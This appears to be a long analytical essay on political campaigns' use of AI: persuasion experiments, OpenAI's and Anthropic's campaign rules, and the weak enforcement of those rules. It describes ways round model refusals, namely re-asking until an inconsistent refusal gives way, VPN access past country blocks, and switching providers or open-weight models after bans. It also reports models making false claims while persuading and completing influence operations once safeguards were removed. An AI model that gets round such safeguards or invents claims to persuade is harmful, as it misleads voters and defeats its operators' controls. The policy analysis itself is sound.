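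Warnings can also make people distrust good information. Li and Aral found that highlighting the AI's confidence lowered trust, both when the display marked only low-confidence text and when it marked high-confidence text too. Aral and colleagues nevertheless recommend highlighting confidence and marking contested claims, citing other experiments in which such signals reduced over-reliance without slowing people down. These results could both be right, since lower trust helps readers if they mainly lose trust in false claims. A builder should therefore test whether people get better at telling true claims from false ones, as well as how much they trust the tool.

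Requiring opposing evidence is the most direct remedy for selective truth. Aral and colleagues want AI search to show when reputable sources disagree. The main danger is false balance. If 97 studies find that a vaccine is safe and 3 don't, giving each side a paragraph misleads readers more than a plain summary would. Seeders can also exploit the requirement, because a tool that must find a counterargument may accept a planted one. A builder can reduce both problems by having the tool report the amount and quality of evidence on each side. In the port report, the tool would write "three of ten studies found fewer injuries" and link to all ten, provided it had found them all.

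### Can a few experts check for everyone?

Defenders of source links can reply that most readers don't need to check them. Few people read a company's accounts, but analysts and reporters do, and the risk of being caught discourages the company from misreporting. If 10,000 people read the same AI-written report and 1% of them check a given claim, that is about 100 checkers. One competent critic who publishes the error could protect the other 9,999 readers.

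This works only if those readers have the same text. A published report meets this condition, but a private chat usually doesn't. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) examines how AI search results vary even when someone repeats the same question. Suppose a planted page appears in 30% of the answers to a question about a candidate. A journalist who asks once has a 30% chance of seeing it, and asking ten times raises the chance of seeing it at least once to 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Personalised answers would make the page harder to find, because the journalist may never get the version that a particular group of voters sees.

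The checker also needs the skill to judge the source, access to it, and a reason to spend the time. Marketplace's David Brancaccio asked ChatGPT about a campaign-finance measure on California's ballot and got information about an old bond measure, also called Proposition 4. Someone who knew a little about the ballot could spot that error, but finding the seven missing port studies would require knowledge of the field and perhaps days of work. AI search may also weaken the organisations that pay for such work. Agarwal and Sen's results imply fewer visits to publishers, and Shi and colleagues found that websites funded by advertising got a much smaller share of ChatGPT's referrals than of Google's.

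Finally, a correction has to reach the people who saw the error, soon enough to matter. A newspaper can correct an article on its website, but a voter who closed a chat window last week won't see a correction unless the provider sends one. Exposure may do a seeder little harm if the provider removes one page and leaves the other 299 in place.

Builders can make it easier for other people to check a tool's answers on readers' behalf. They can give each answer a permanent web address that users may choose to share, along with the full list of pages the tool retrieved. They can also let outsiders run the same question hundreds of times at little cost, and publish how they handled each reported error. Funders can pay journalists and subject experts to test the tools on questions where a false answer would do the most damage, such as how to vote or whether a drug is safe. If only one person ever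 asks a question, nobody else is likely to have checked the answer, so that reader still has to open the link.

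## Rules against political campaign use: where companies draw the line

A campaign that runs its own chatbot can contact voters first, while one that plants pages for chatbots to cite has to wait for voters to ask a question. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group backing the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, texted more than 1.1 million voters, offering a virtual assistant to answer questions about her record. Over 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a growing number of midterm campaigns doing the same. They include the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia, who called himself "personally pretty against AI".

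Some AI companies restrict such uses because a chatbot can argue with thousands of voters at once, and experiments suggest that it argues well.

### How persuasive the models are

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiment, in which 19 language models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model trying to persuade them of it, and then rated their agreement again. Compared with people who had no persuasive chat, they moved about 9 points towards the model's position. When the team contacted some of them a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

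Chatting mattered. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. The team also measured what else made a model more convincing:

| Change | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o, which differed only in its later training | 3.5 points |
| Software that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open-weight models) | 2.3 points |
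| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 points |
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | 1.6 points |
| Tailoring the argument to the individual | 0.4 points |

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. David Rand, one of the researchers, suspects that a chatbot pushed for more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts making them up, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). The false claims don't seem to explain the persuasion, since one model that the team told to fabricate information made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

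The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions shifted people's views by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims it produced were inaccurate.

Lin and colleagues recruited 2,306 US citizens before the 2024 presidential election and had each chat with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that three rounds of messages raised support for the model's candidate by around 2 to 3 points out of 100, and that about a third of this effect remained a month later. They put the effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of vote choice. A chat about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs moved opinions further, by more than 10 points, perhaps because few people had firm views on it.

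Lin and colleagues told the models to stick to facts. Most of the models' claims were accurate, but in the United States, Canada and Poland, models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-wing ones, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

### Does a campaign need a leading model?

The *Science* experiment also tested whether a small open-weight model could match a large commercial one. Hackenburg's team had Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, write at least 12 replies at each turn. A second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, predicted which reply would change the person's mind most, and the software sent that one. This raised Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

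The second model was a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained through OpenAI's own service, so the experiment doesn't quite show that a campaign could do this without a leading company's help. But choosing among 12 replies is probably easier than writing them, and open-weight models have improved a great deal since then. A campaign would also need thousands of recorded conversations in which it knew whose mind had changed, which few campaigns have.

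### AI against people who persuade for a living

Campaigns already employ people to persuade voters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader. Ordinary people moved opinion by 4.7 points and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The AI moved it by about 13. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

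Debaters then practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, though the improvement could have been chance. They matched the AI only when the team made it reply as slowly and briefly as a person, with about 50 words after a minute and a half instead of almost 300 words almost instantly.

Campaign texts are short too. Javaid (2026) reports in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that Tom Carroll, whose company Convos built the Wisconsin assistant, advises campaigns to have their bots say a sentence, introduce themselves and ask a question. Keeping messages this short probably gives up much of the AI's advantage in each conversation. But a campaign would still have the equivalent of a coached championship debater in every chat, and could run thousands of chats at once.

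Changing people's opinions and getting them to act seem to require different methods. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the larger of two experiments, a chat with an AI raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Presenting facts about the issue changed opinions most but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. The chats increased signing mostly among people who already supported the cause, whereas they changed opinions mostly among those who didn't. A campaign may therefore gain more by using AI to get its supporters to donate and vote than by using it to argue with opponents.

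### From a survey to an election

These experiments probably overstate what a chatbot can do in an election. The petition experiments paid people to take part, and Lin's participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Voters can ignore a text, and they also hear from the other side. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, thinks persuasive ability may be harder to turn into influence outside the laboratory.

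Response rates support this. Fewer than 1% of the Wisconsin voters replied. Vector Political, another company that sells AI texting, told Javaid that the 2.5 million texts it had sent this year led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about 1 for every 100 texts.

By a rough calculation, plain reminders to supporters would gain a campaign more votes than the assistant's conversations. If all 10,000 people who replied in Wisconsin had a full conversation, and it changed the votes of 3 in 100, the assistant would have switched 300 votes. That rate is generous, since moving people 3 points on a 100-point scale usually won't change their votes. Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly, study finds* reports that ordinary campaign texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points in the 2018 midterms. At that rate, reminders to 1.1 million supporters would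 bring out 2,750 extra voters. The switched votes would be worth 600 even if each counts twice because the opponent also loses one.

The calculation would change if voters started the conversations themselves or if many more of them replied, and it can't replace a field test. The Wisconsin figures include no comparison group, so they can't show whether the assistant changed any votes. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) examines candidates' websites, X posts and emails from 2023 to 2025, and reports that campaigns increasingly use AI-generated content and don't disclose it. It measures how much of this content campaigns produce, but not whether it works.

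### OpenAI restricts volume and automation

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities". Demobilisation means discouraging people from voting. Taken literally, the rule would stop a campaign from using ChatGPT for almost anything. A copy of the policies from October 2025 has the same wording.

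OpenAI's actual rule is narrower. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a help page, defines campaigning as producing or distributing *scaled campaign messaging*, meaning bulk messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, whether the advocacy is direct or implied. Nobody may use OpenAI's services to:

- write or send campaign emails, texts, posts or personalised ads in bulk
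- write separate messages for different people or groups, even if a person reviews each one
- decide which voter, donor or audience should get which message
- run a campaign chatbot that talks to the public
- create fake endorsements, testimonials or letters from voters.

Campaigns may use the same services to write internal memos, summarise polls and public records, analyse data, brainstorm slogans, and draft a speech or script that a person will deliver. OpenAI says the limits are meant to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI, which implies that it may relax them later.

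In June, Bernard (2026) pointed out in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that the company's election statement was narrower than its formal policy. The help page resolves this difference for campaigning, but it doesn't define lobbying, which the policy also prohibits, so a patients' group still can't tell whether it may ask for help with a letter to a legislator.

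OpenAI also refuses political advertisements in ChatGPT. Its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) presents this as consistent with the ban on scaled messaging, and an October update confirmed it. The advertising rule addresses a different risk from the messaging ban, because it limits what a campaign can buy from OpenAI rather than what it can make with the model. A campaign that can't buy an advertisement next to an answer can still publish pages designed to change the answer, as Visigent proposed to do for Mike Minogue.

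OpenAI's advertising ban may not last, because the company has promised it only for "this cycle" and the audience is valuable. Campaigns & Elections' *OpenAI Outlines Election Safeguards Ahead of Midterms* reports a poll in which about one in five voters said they had used AI, or might use it, to learn about politics or decide how to vote.

### Anthropic gave up its general ban

Anthropic used to have the stricter rule. Its *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) says its policy prohibited campaigning, including promoting a candidate or party and asking for votes or donations. In May 2024 Anthropic added rules on influence campaigns, voter targeting and impersonation. Most of the election-related violations it found around that year's US election were political campaigning.

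Anthropic announced in its *Usage policy update* (2025) that it would replace the general ban from 15 September 2025. Users had complained that the ban also hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. Anthropic now prohibits uses that are deceptive, disrupt democratic processes, or involve "voter and campaign targeting".

Anthropic has loosened its rules on campaign use considerably. In 2024, promoting a candidate was a violation. Anthropic's tests of whether its models follow its election rules now include 300 legitimate requests that Claude should help with, and *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives creating campaign content as an example.

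### Google, Meta and xAI have said less

Google's election page, as Bernard described it in June, relies mostly on existing rules against deception in search, advertising and YouTube videos. It doesn't explain how Google prevents people from making deceptive political content with Gemini. Meta's election statement covers labels for AI-generated advertisements and efforts against covert influence campaigns, but not Meta's chatbot or Llama models. Llama's terms prohibit creating or promoting disinformation, though Meta can't monitor downloaded copies. xAI had no clear election policy, and its chatbot Grok would reportedly endorse candidates.

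Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, prohibits any use for political campaigns.

### Six borderline tasks

The difference between OpenAI and Anthropic is easiest to see in specific tasks. OpenAI names many of them, but Anthropic's announcements describe broader categories, so some entries in Anthropic's column are inferences.

| Task for a campaign | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise 20 polls for the manager | Allowed | Allowed |
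| Draft one speech for the candidate to give | Allowed | Allowed |
| Find the issues that matter most to undecided voters in a county | Allowed, as data analysis | Probably allowed, if it doesn't single out voters |
| Write 50 versions of an honest email for 50 groups of supporters | Prohibited | Unclear, since campaign content is allowed but targeting isn't |
| Decide which message each voter should get | Prohibited | Prohibited |
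| Run a chatbot, labelled as AI, that answers voters' questions for the candidate | Prohibited | Probably allowed, if it is honest and doesn't target voters |

None of the six tasks involves deception, so the rules Bernard describes for Google and Meta wouldn't clearly prohibit any of them. Perplexity's ban could cover all six, including the poll summary.

A campaign email written in 50 versions is the hardest case under Anthropic's rules. If the versions differ only in which local hospital they mention, few people would call this targeting. It looks more like targeting if the campaign uses shopping records to guess who is afraid of crime and sends those people the frightening version. Anthropic doesn't say in its announcement where tailoring a message becomes targeting.

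### Campaigns can keep their private insight

Both companies allow most of what an epistemic AI tool does for a campaign. Suppose a campaign collects 40,000 written survey answers from voters in port towns. It uses a model to analyze them overnight and learns that people who say they worry about port safety are mostly worried about losing their jobs. The candidate rewrites one speech and visits two union halls, while the opponent, who has read only the published polls, keeps talking about safety inspections.

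The campaign has a private signal without having broken either company's rules. It could also use a different company's chatbot to hold the conversations and then have ChatGPT summarise what voters said, as long as it didn't build profiles of individuals. Vector Political already promotes its texting as a way to listen to voters as well as persuade them. The rules therefore restrict persuasion far more than the knowledge that guides it.

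Companies have good reasons not to restrict campaigns' use of AI for analysis. A provider can't easily tell a campaign's poll summary from a reporter's, and cheap analysis helps poorer campaigns most. But campaign rules are unlikely to make voters and campaigns equally well informed. Publishing good polls and the data behind them would do more toward that goal.

### The case for narrow rules

Trying to persuade voters is a normal part of democracy, and a candidate who does it honestly with AI has done nothing obviously wrong. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Anthropic's rules roughly follow this distinction, but OpenAI's don't, since they prohibit even truthful campaign emails if they are produced in bulk.

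AI conversations may be better than the campaign messages they replace. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* contrasts the calm, evidence-based chats in the experiments with emails, ads and robocalls designed to provoke fear or anger. A voter who asks a campaign's assistant about a tax plan can also get an answer in 30 seconds, in almost any language.

A broad ban also hurts small campaigns more than large ones. A Senate candidate can hire writers to produce 50 emails, but a school board candidate probably can't. Parsi's team used chatbots so that voters would feel someone was listening, in a race where volunteers are presumably scarce.

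### The case for broad rules

A rule against deception works best when the deceiver knows that the claims are false. In the experiments, the models became less accurate when the researchers asked them to be persuasive and informative, as any honest campaign would. Lin's models made false claims even when told to stay factual. A campaign could therefore send 100,000 voters a mixture of true and false statements without realizing it or meaning to deceive anyone.

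Providers can also detect volume more easily than dishonesty. Software can count 50 versions of an email, but someone has to check the claims to judge whether they are deceptive, and the campaign may know facts about its opponent that the provider doesn't.

Requiring campaigns to disclose that voters are talking to an AI is a popular compromise. California and North Dakota already require this disclosure in the first message, according to Javaid. Voters deserve to know, but disclosure may not weaken the persuasion much, since the people in both 2025 studies knew they were talking to an AI and it still changed their minds. Disclosure also doesn't make what the AI tells voters more accurate.

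The experiments support some of OpenAI's prohibitions better than others. The ban on public chatbots is best supported, because conversation was much more persuasive than a written message and the AI's advantage over people came from its speed and volume. Writing 50 versions of an email is less worrying, since tailoring an argument added less than half a point. The ban on matching messages to voters is harder to judge. Tailoring adds little once a conversation has started, but choosing whom to contact could matter a lot if AI is best at getting existing supporters to act. Both companies ban this matching, and the ban also protects voters' privacy.

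A better rule might allow campaign emails and other ordinary writing, but prohibit automated persuasive conversations unless the campaign limits the assistant to claims that a person has checked. Convos says its Wisconsin assistant relied only on material from the group that ran it. That should reduce invented facts, but it doesn't protect against errors in the group's own material.

### Are the lines arbitrary?

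Some of OpenAI's distinctions look odd. It lets a speechwriter use ChatGPT to draft a speech that ten million people will watch, but doesn't let a volunteer use it to write separate emails for three groups of 20 neighbours. It also lets a campaign brainstorm a slogan for a candidate to say aloud, but prohibits asking for a series of posts built around it.

OpenAI can reply that any limit on volume will look arbitrary near the edge, as a speed limit does. It can also reply that everyone hears the same speech, so opponents and reporters can answer it, but if 50 groups get 50 different emails, each group may see a promise that contradicts what the others were told. This second point is a good argument for restricting private messages sent to separate groups, but a weaker one for restricting public posts, which anyone can read and answer.

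Unclear rules are a bigger problem than odd ones, because cautious campaigns will avoid uses that are allowed while careless ones carry on regardless. For example, OpenAI's election statement permits translation, but its help page prohibits any workflow that "creates or adapts" scaled messaging. A campaign that wants to translate its leaflet into Spanish could reasonably read those two pages as allowing or forbidding it. OpenAI could fix this by adding leaflet translation to its list of permitted or prohibited uses.

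## How campaign rules are enforced and avoided

OpenAI's ban on scaled campaign messaging depends on how many people will get a message, which a chat rarely reveals. Suppose a campaign worker asks ChatGPT for a 40-word text about a hospital closure, pastes the answer into a texting service and sends it to 40,000 voters. OpenAI sees only the request for the text. A student or a reporter could make the same request, and so could a candidate preparing remarks for a town meeting, which the rules allow.

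### From refusal to ban

The first check is the model's refusal, which is the only check that works before the user has the text. According to Mozilla (2024), a developer can make a model refuse political requests by training it to do so or by listing them in the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. Refusals work best when someone states a forbidden purpose, such as inventing testimonials from voters, and work badly for rules about volume, because the model usually sees one conversation at a time.

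*Classifiers*, programs that sort text into categories, can scan everything an account produces. OpenAI told the news site Semafor in 2023 that it was building one to flag requests for large volumes of text that seemed related to elections or lobbying. Anthropic also uses classifiers to look for violations of its election rules. Such a program could flag an account that wrote 300 appeals to voters in an afternoon, but a worker who asked for one text would not stand out.

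Most of the accounts a classifier flags may be innocent. In an invented example, 200 out of 100,000 business accounts belong to campaigns that break the rule. A classifier that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 160 campaign accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones. Kim Malfacini, who worked on OpenAI's product policy, said in 2023 that the company didn't want to accidentally block disease-prevention campaigns or small businesses' marketing, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies*.

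People therefore have to review suspicious accounts, and they can compare what an account wrote with what has appeared online. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that started with AI-generated social media posts and led to a supposed think tank in Israel, whose website contained copied academic work. This method depends on the operation publishing its material, because reviewers can't see private texts sent to voters.

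Reviewers sometimes catch an operation without seeing it make propaganda. In October 2026 OpenAI banned Russian accounts linked to a front organisation in Latin America. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them create campaign content, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). A domestic campaign that discusses its plans elsewhere would leave reviewers much less evidence.

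OpenAI can restrict or close an account, and the user can appeal. Keeping people out is harder. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, but these operators got in through VPNs, which hide a user's location.

Contract terms are meant to bind companies that build products on a model. OpenAI required developers to register their applications until November 2022, then switched to automated and manual monitoring, according to the changelog in its usage policies. Since 20 November 2026 it has required prior approval again, but only for services that give other people direct access to its models. A texting company that uses a model inside its own product doesn't need this approval, although the ban on campaign chatbots still applies to it. The texting company knows who is sending each message and which numbers receive it, while OpenAI may see only requests from that company's account.

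### OpenAI acted on what it could see from outside

In 2023, FiscalNote, a Washington company that supplies data to lobbyists, announced in a press release that it would use ChatGPT to raise productivity in lobbying and advocacy. OpenAI objected, in one of its early political interventions, and FiscalNote replaced those lines with a note limiting ChatGPT's use to grassroots advocacy campaigns, Semafor reported.

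The case involved two FiscalNote products. VoterVoice helps well-funded groups send hundreds of millions of targeted messages to elected officials. SmartCheck used ChatGPT to coach grassroots groups on their email campaigns, and OpenAI didn't object to it. FiscalNote said it had never intended to break the rules. OpenAI changed how FiscalNote described its products, but it's unclear whether this changed what any customer did.

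OpenAI did much less about private requests. Later in 2023, The Washington Post asked ChatGPT to write a message urging suburban women in their forties to vote for Donald Trump and a case for Joe Biden aimed at city dwellers in their twenties. ChatGPT wrote both immediately, although OpenAI had announced its ban in March. Malfacini conceded that the rules were nuanced and would be hard to enforce.

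Malfacini also told The New York Times that campaigns could use OpenAI's tools and that the company was trying to prevent "scaled use". A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, quotes this and notes that it seemed to conflict with another OpenAI policy. Even customers who wanted to comply would therefore have struggled to know what the rule was.

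Mozilla ran a similar test on 15 January 2024, the day OpenAI published its approach to that year's elections. With an ordinary paid subscription and no special tricks, the researcher Jesse McCrosky got campaign ads for several types of voter in about five minutes. McCrosky acknowledged that moderators might review such chats later, but a real campaign would already have its ads by then.

The start-up Delphi built Dean.Bot, a public chatbot that imitated the Democratic congressman Dean Phillips, for a super PAC supporting his presidential bid. (A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on an election but must operate independently of the candidate.) OpenAI responded by barring Delphi from its platform in early 2024, and the super PAC reportedly planned to try again with an open-source model, according to The Verge Today's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation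 action*.

OpenAI also suspended a chatbot representing Robert F. Kennedy Jr., another presidential candidate. *Promise and Peril* (Jackson and Harper, 2025) reports that the chatbot came back after switching to a different model provider. The ban didn't stop the Kennedy campaign from using the chatbot, even though a public chatbot that speaks for a candidate is about as easy to detect as a breach can be.

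### What The Washington Post found in 2026

The Washington Post returned to the subject in early September 2026 with *ChatGPT bans campaigns from using AI to make ads. They're doing it anyway*. It found that 39 congressional candidates had reported paying OpenAI, and that two had listed advertising as the purpose. In the newspaper's tests, ChatGPT refused some prompts and answered identical ones on the same day.

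The payments are weak evidence of rule-breaking, because campaigns may use ChatGPT to summarise polls or plan events. Even the two campaigns that listed advertising might only have brainstormed slogans, which OpenAI allows. Spending reports also miss staff who use free or personal accounts, and may not show what a consultant bought, so the number of campaigns using ChatGPT is probably well above 39. The reports don't show how many broke the rules.

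The inconsistent refusals are stronger evidence of poor enforcement. OpenAI's help page on campaigning had almost the same wording in June and September, so a rule change is unlikely to explain them. A language model's output is partly random, and two accounts may be running different versions or settings. Refusals like these mostly stop people who ask only once. If a model refuses a request 70% of the time, someone who asks three times has a 66% chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.7³).

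OpenAI later set up a "war room" for the midterms, which focused on preventing its models from going rogue or being used against its terms (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races*). On election day, it monitored misinformation and supported voters, according to WPXI's *Election 2026* (2026). More staff can react faster to a fake video or a public chatbot, but they still can't see a text that a campaign sends through another company.

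### Anthropic's near-perfect score

In April 2026, Anthropic reported much better results from testing its own models on 600 prompts about elections, half of them harmful and half legitimate. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to every prompt and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8% of them.

This doesn't contradict The Washington Post's findings, partly because the two companies have different rules. Anthropic allows campaign content, so Claude passes the test by helping with it. The harmful prompts in the test include attempts to generate election misinformation, which a model can often recognise from the request. OpenAI asks its model to help enforce a limit on scale, but the request may not show the scale.

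Anthropic also ran a harder test in which a simulated bad actor worked through an influence operation over several messages. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%. This test is probably a better guide than the 600 single prompts to how Claude handles real users who persist. Results should be better in deployment, where Anthropic adds monitoring and further instructions.

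A perfect score also doesn't rule out failures. A model that refuses all 300 harmful prompts in a test could still answer as many as 1% of similar prompts, and it could fail more often on prompts unlike those in the test.

The test also ends when the model replies. Suppose Claude writes an accurate email about a candidate's tax plan, and the customer sends it to 100,000 people under the name of a charity that doesn't exist. Claude's reply would pass the test, because the deception happened afterwards.

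Anthropic also tested whether its models could run an influence operation from start to finish without human prompting. With safeguards, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without them, Opus 4.7 and a stronger model, Mythos Preview, completed more than half. Anthropic says the models would still need substantial human direction. But the results show that preventing this misuse depends heavily on safeguards, which users can remove from an open-weight model.

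### Where a blocked campaign can go

A campaign that OpenAI turns away can use a general-purpose model from another company, as Kennedy's did, or run an open-weight model, as the super PAC behind Dean.Bot planned to. Running an open-weight model takes more technical skill, but there is no provider that can close the campaign's account.

Specialist vendors are easier to use. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* describes how Convos, the company behind the Wisconsin assistant, sets up a new one using the candidate's biography, policies and events, which the client supplies. Convos worked with 10 campaigns last year. Javaid reported that it was aiming for more than 100 this year and had reached about half of that by July.

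Convos has competitors. In June, aKillion and Subtext launched IONCandidate, a texting platform for political campaigns (Subtext, 2026). Vector Political told Javaid that some people had talked to its assistant for hours.

These companies openly sell what OpenAI forbids, but they aren't necessarily breaking any rule, because other models have different terms. A voter who gets a text can't tell which model wrote it, and outsiders may not learn which campaigns are customers. Vector's Marty Santalucia told Javaid that clients avoid publicity, partly to protect their methods and partly because they don't know how the public will react.

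Outside groups can also hire vendors to campaign for a candidate. In Wisconsin, the Defend Our Courts PAC hired Convos, according to Deseret News. OpenAI's campaign rules cover such groups as well as official campaigns. But closing a group's account wouldn't affect the candidate's account, and another group could open one with a different vendor.

The Dallas Express reports that political spending on AI in Texas ranges from six-figure sums from super PACs to software subscriptions under $200. Cost alone is therefore unlikely to keep many campaigns from finding a substitute.

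### How much OpenAI's ban prevents

The formula in the opening section gives a rough idea of the effect. The figures below are invented, but their general pattern is based on the record, which suggests that OpenAI can find public chatbots fairly easily, rarely stops private writing, and has many competitors in both.

| | Public campaign chatbots | Bulk emails and texts |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns that rely on OpenAI | 40% | 60% |
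| Share of those that OpenAI stops | 80% | 15% |
| Share of those with no good substitute | 5% | 10% |
| Campaigns prevented | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Campaigns prevented with perfect enforcement | 2% | 6% |

On these figures, better monitoring would hardly change the number of chatbots. It would have more effect on bulk writing, but OpenAI would have to read far more of its customers' work, and most of the campaigns it stopped would go elsewhere.

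The formula leaves out delay and deterrence, so it probably somewhat understates the ban's effect. Kennedy's campaign, for example, had to rebuild at least part of its system before its chatbot could return.

Whether the ban is defensive depends on which few campaigns it prevents. The formula counts every campaign that breaks the rule, including one that sends truthful reminders about a school board vote. An honest campaign is more likely to stop than a deceptive operator, who has already decided to ignore rules and will probably look for another tool. For ordinary emails, the public could therefore lose more than deceivers do, in which case the ban would fail the test.

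The ban on persuasive chatbots has a better chance of passing. In the persuasion experiments, chatbots made false claims even when no one intended to deceive, so voters may benefit when an honest campaign doesn't run one. But one company's refusal has little benefit while Convos and its competitors are available. The benefit would grow if the main model providers all required vendors to limit their assistants to checked claims.

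### Careful campaigns pay more than small ones

Small campaigns have the most to gain from AI. In UCI's *New California platform uses AI to help campaigns better reach voters* (2026), Louis DeSipio, an expert on electoral politics, says he thinks it could help people considering running for school board or city council, since local races seldom have high-powered consultants. Deseret News reports that Zohran Mamdani, now mayor of New York, used AI chatbots to organise volunteers and attract influencers while the party establishment opposed him.

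A strictly enforced ban would hurt such candidates most. But OpenAI doesn't enforce its ban strictly, and cheap alternatives exist, so how much the ban hurts a campaign probably depends less on its size than on how carefully it follows the rules. Suppose two candidates for the same school board each have a $20 subscription. One reads OpenAI's help page and spends two evenings writing emails to different neighbourhoods. The other never reads it and has ChatGPT write similar emails in ten minutes. The second candidate gains an advantage with little risk of being banned.

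Using spending reports to enforce the rules could make this worse. The two candidates who listed advertising were open about why they had paid OpenAI. If OpenAI closed accounts over such entries, other campaigns would soon learn to write "software" instead. OpenAI would do better to use the reports to find campaigns that need advice about the rules.

The parties also differ in how readily they use AI. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) cites a survey in which 64% of Republican consultants used AI daily, compared with 49% of Democrats. The Democratic National Committee doesn't let its staff use ChatGPT or Claude but allows Gemini, which an official said works better with its existing tools. Axios attributes the gap in use partly to Democrats' worries about privacy and jobs. Providers' rules don't explain the gap, but a rule that mainly deters cautious people could widen it.

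Republicans are also using AI to simulate how groups of voters would react to events and advertisements. Operatives told Axios that one such tool, Aaru, is much faster and cheaper than traditional polling. A ban on bulk messages does not restrict this use of AI.

### Rules for sending messages

Disclosure laws apply to the message, so a campaign can't avoid them by changing models. According to the public broadcaster OPB (2026), more than 30 states regulate AI in campaign ads, and most of them require disclosure. Oregon did so in 2024 for images manipulated with AI. Deseret News counts 29 states that ban political deepfakes or require disclosure, and reports that there is no federal rule. New Jersey may soon require campaigns to disclose when they use generative AI to give voters election information, as California and North Dakota already do for text assistants.

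Campaigns don't always comply with disclosure rules. In the Texas Senate primary, an AI-generated advertisement for Ken Paxton that showed John Cornyn dancing with a Democrat carried a small disclosure, but an entirely AI-generated reply from Cornyn had none. The laws can also be hard to apply. In July, Oregon officials were still considering whether one AI-made advertisement had needed a disclaimer.

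Labels help people outside the campaigns see which ads use AI. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) identified at least 164 political ads made or enhanced with AI, partly by searching for AI disclaimers. These ads had cost almost $80 million. The project says its total is too low, since it can easily miss an ad that has no label and gets no press coverage.

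Recipients can't be relied on to spot AI writing. Semafor describes an experiment in which Cornell researchers sent more than 30,000 emails, some written by people and some by AI, to over 7,000 state legislators. The legislators were only slightly less likely to answer the AI-written ones. It makes sense to put the duty to disclose on senders, because they know how their messages were made.

A disclosure rule seems to do little harm to honest campaigns. Convos encourages its clients to disclose the AI in their first text, and its co-founder Andrew Missey says some people have longer conversations when they know they are texting with an AI, though this is an anecdote from someone selling the product. Josh Justice, who runs the texting company Peerly, told Javaid that a disclaimer makes AI texting much better but defeats the original purpose of having people talk to voters.

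Phone companies have information that AI providers lack, such as which number is sending 40,000 texts and who is getting them. *Political Text Messaging*, a guide from the texting vendor Call Loop, says phone companies also require political campaigns to register with The Campaign Registry, which checks that a sender is legitimate. Apple now filters some solicitations out of the main inbox, which makes campaign texts harder to deliver, whether a person or an AI wrote them. Voters can also opt out, and Convos says its system recognises when someone wants the texts to stop.

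| Control | What the enforcer can know | Can a campaign avoid it by changing models? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI provider's ban | The request and the account | Yes | The real sender and the audience |
| Disclosure law | The message, if someone reports it | No | Unlabelled AI that nobody notices |
| Carrier registration | The sender, the volume and the recipients | No | False claims, and messages sent by other routes |

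Delivery limits apply to honest and dishonest messages alike. A filter that hides a scam may also hide a reminder that a polling place has moved, and registration may be harder for a new campaign than for an established one. Carriers also have no control over chatbots on websites or messages on social media. Having carriers judge whether political messages are true would be worse, since a phone company could then block a candidate's accurate criticism of phone companies.

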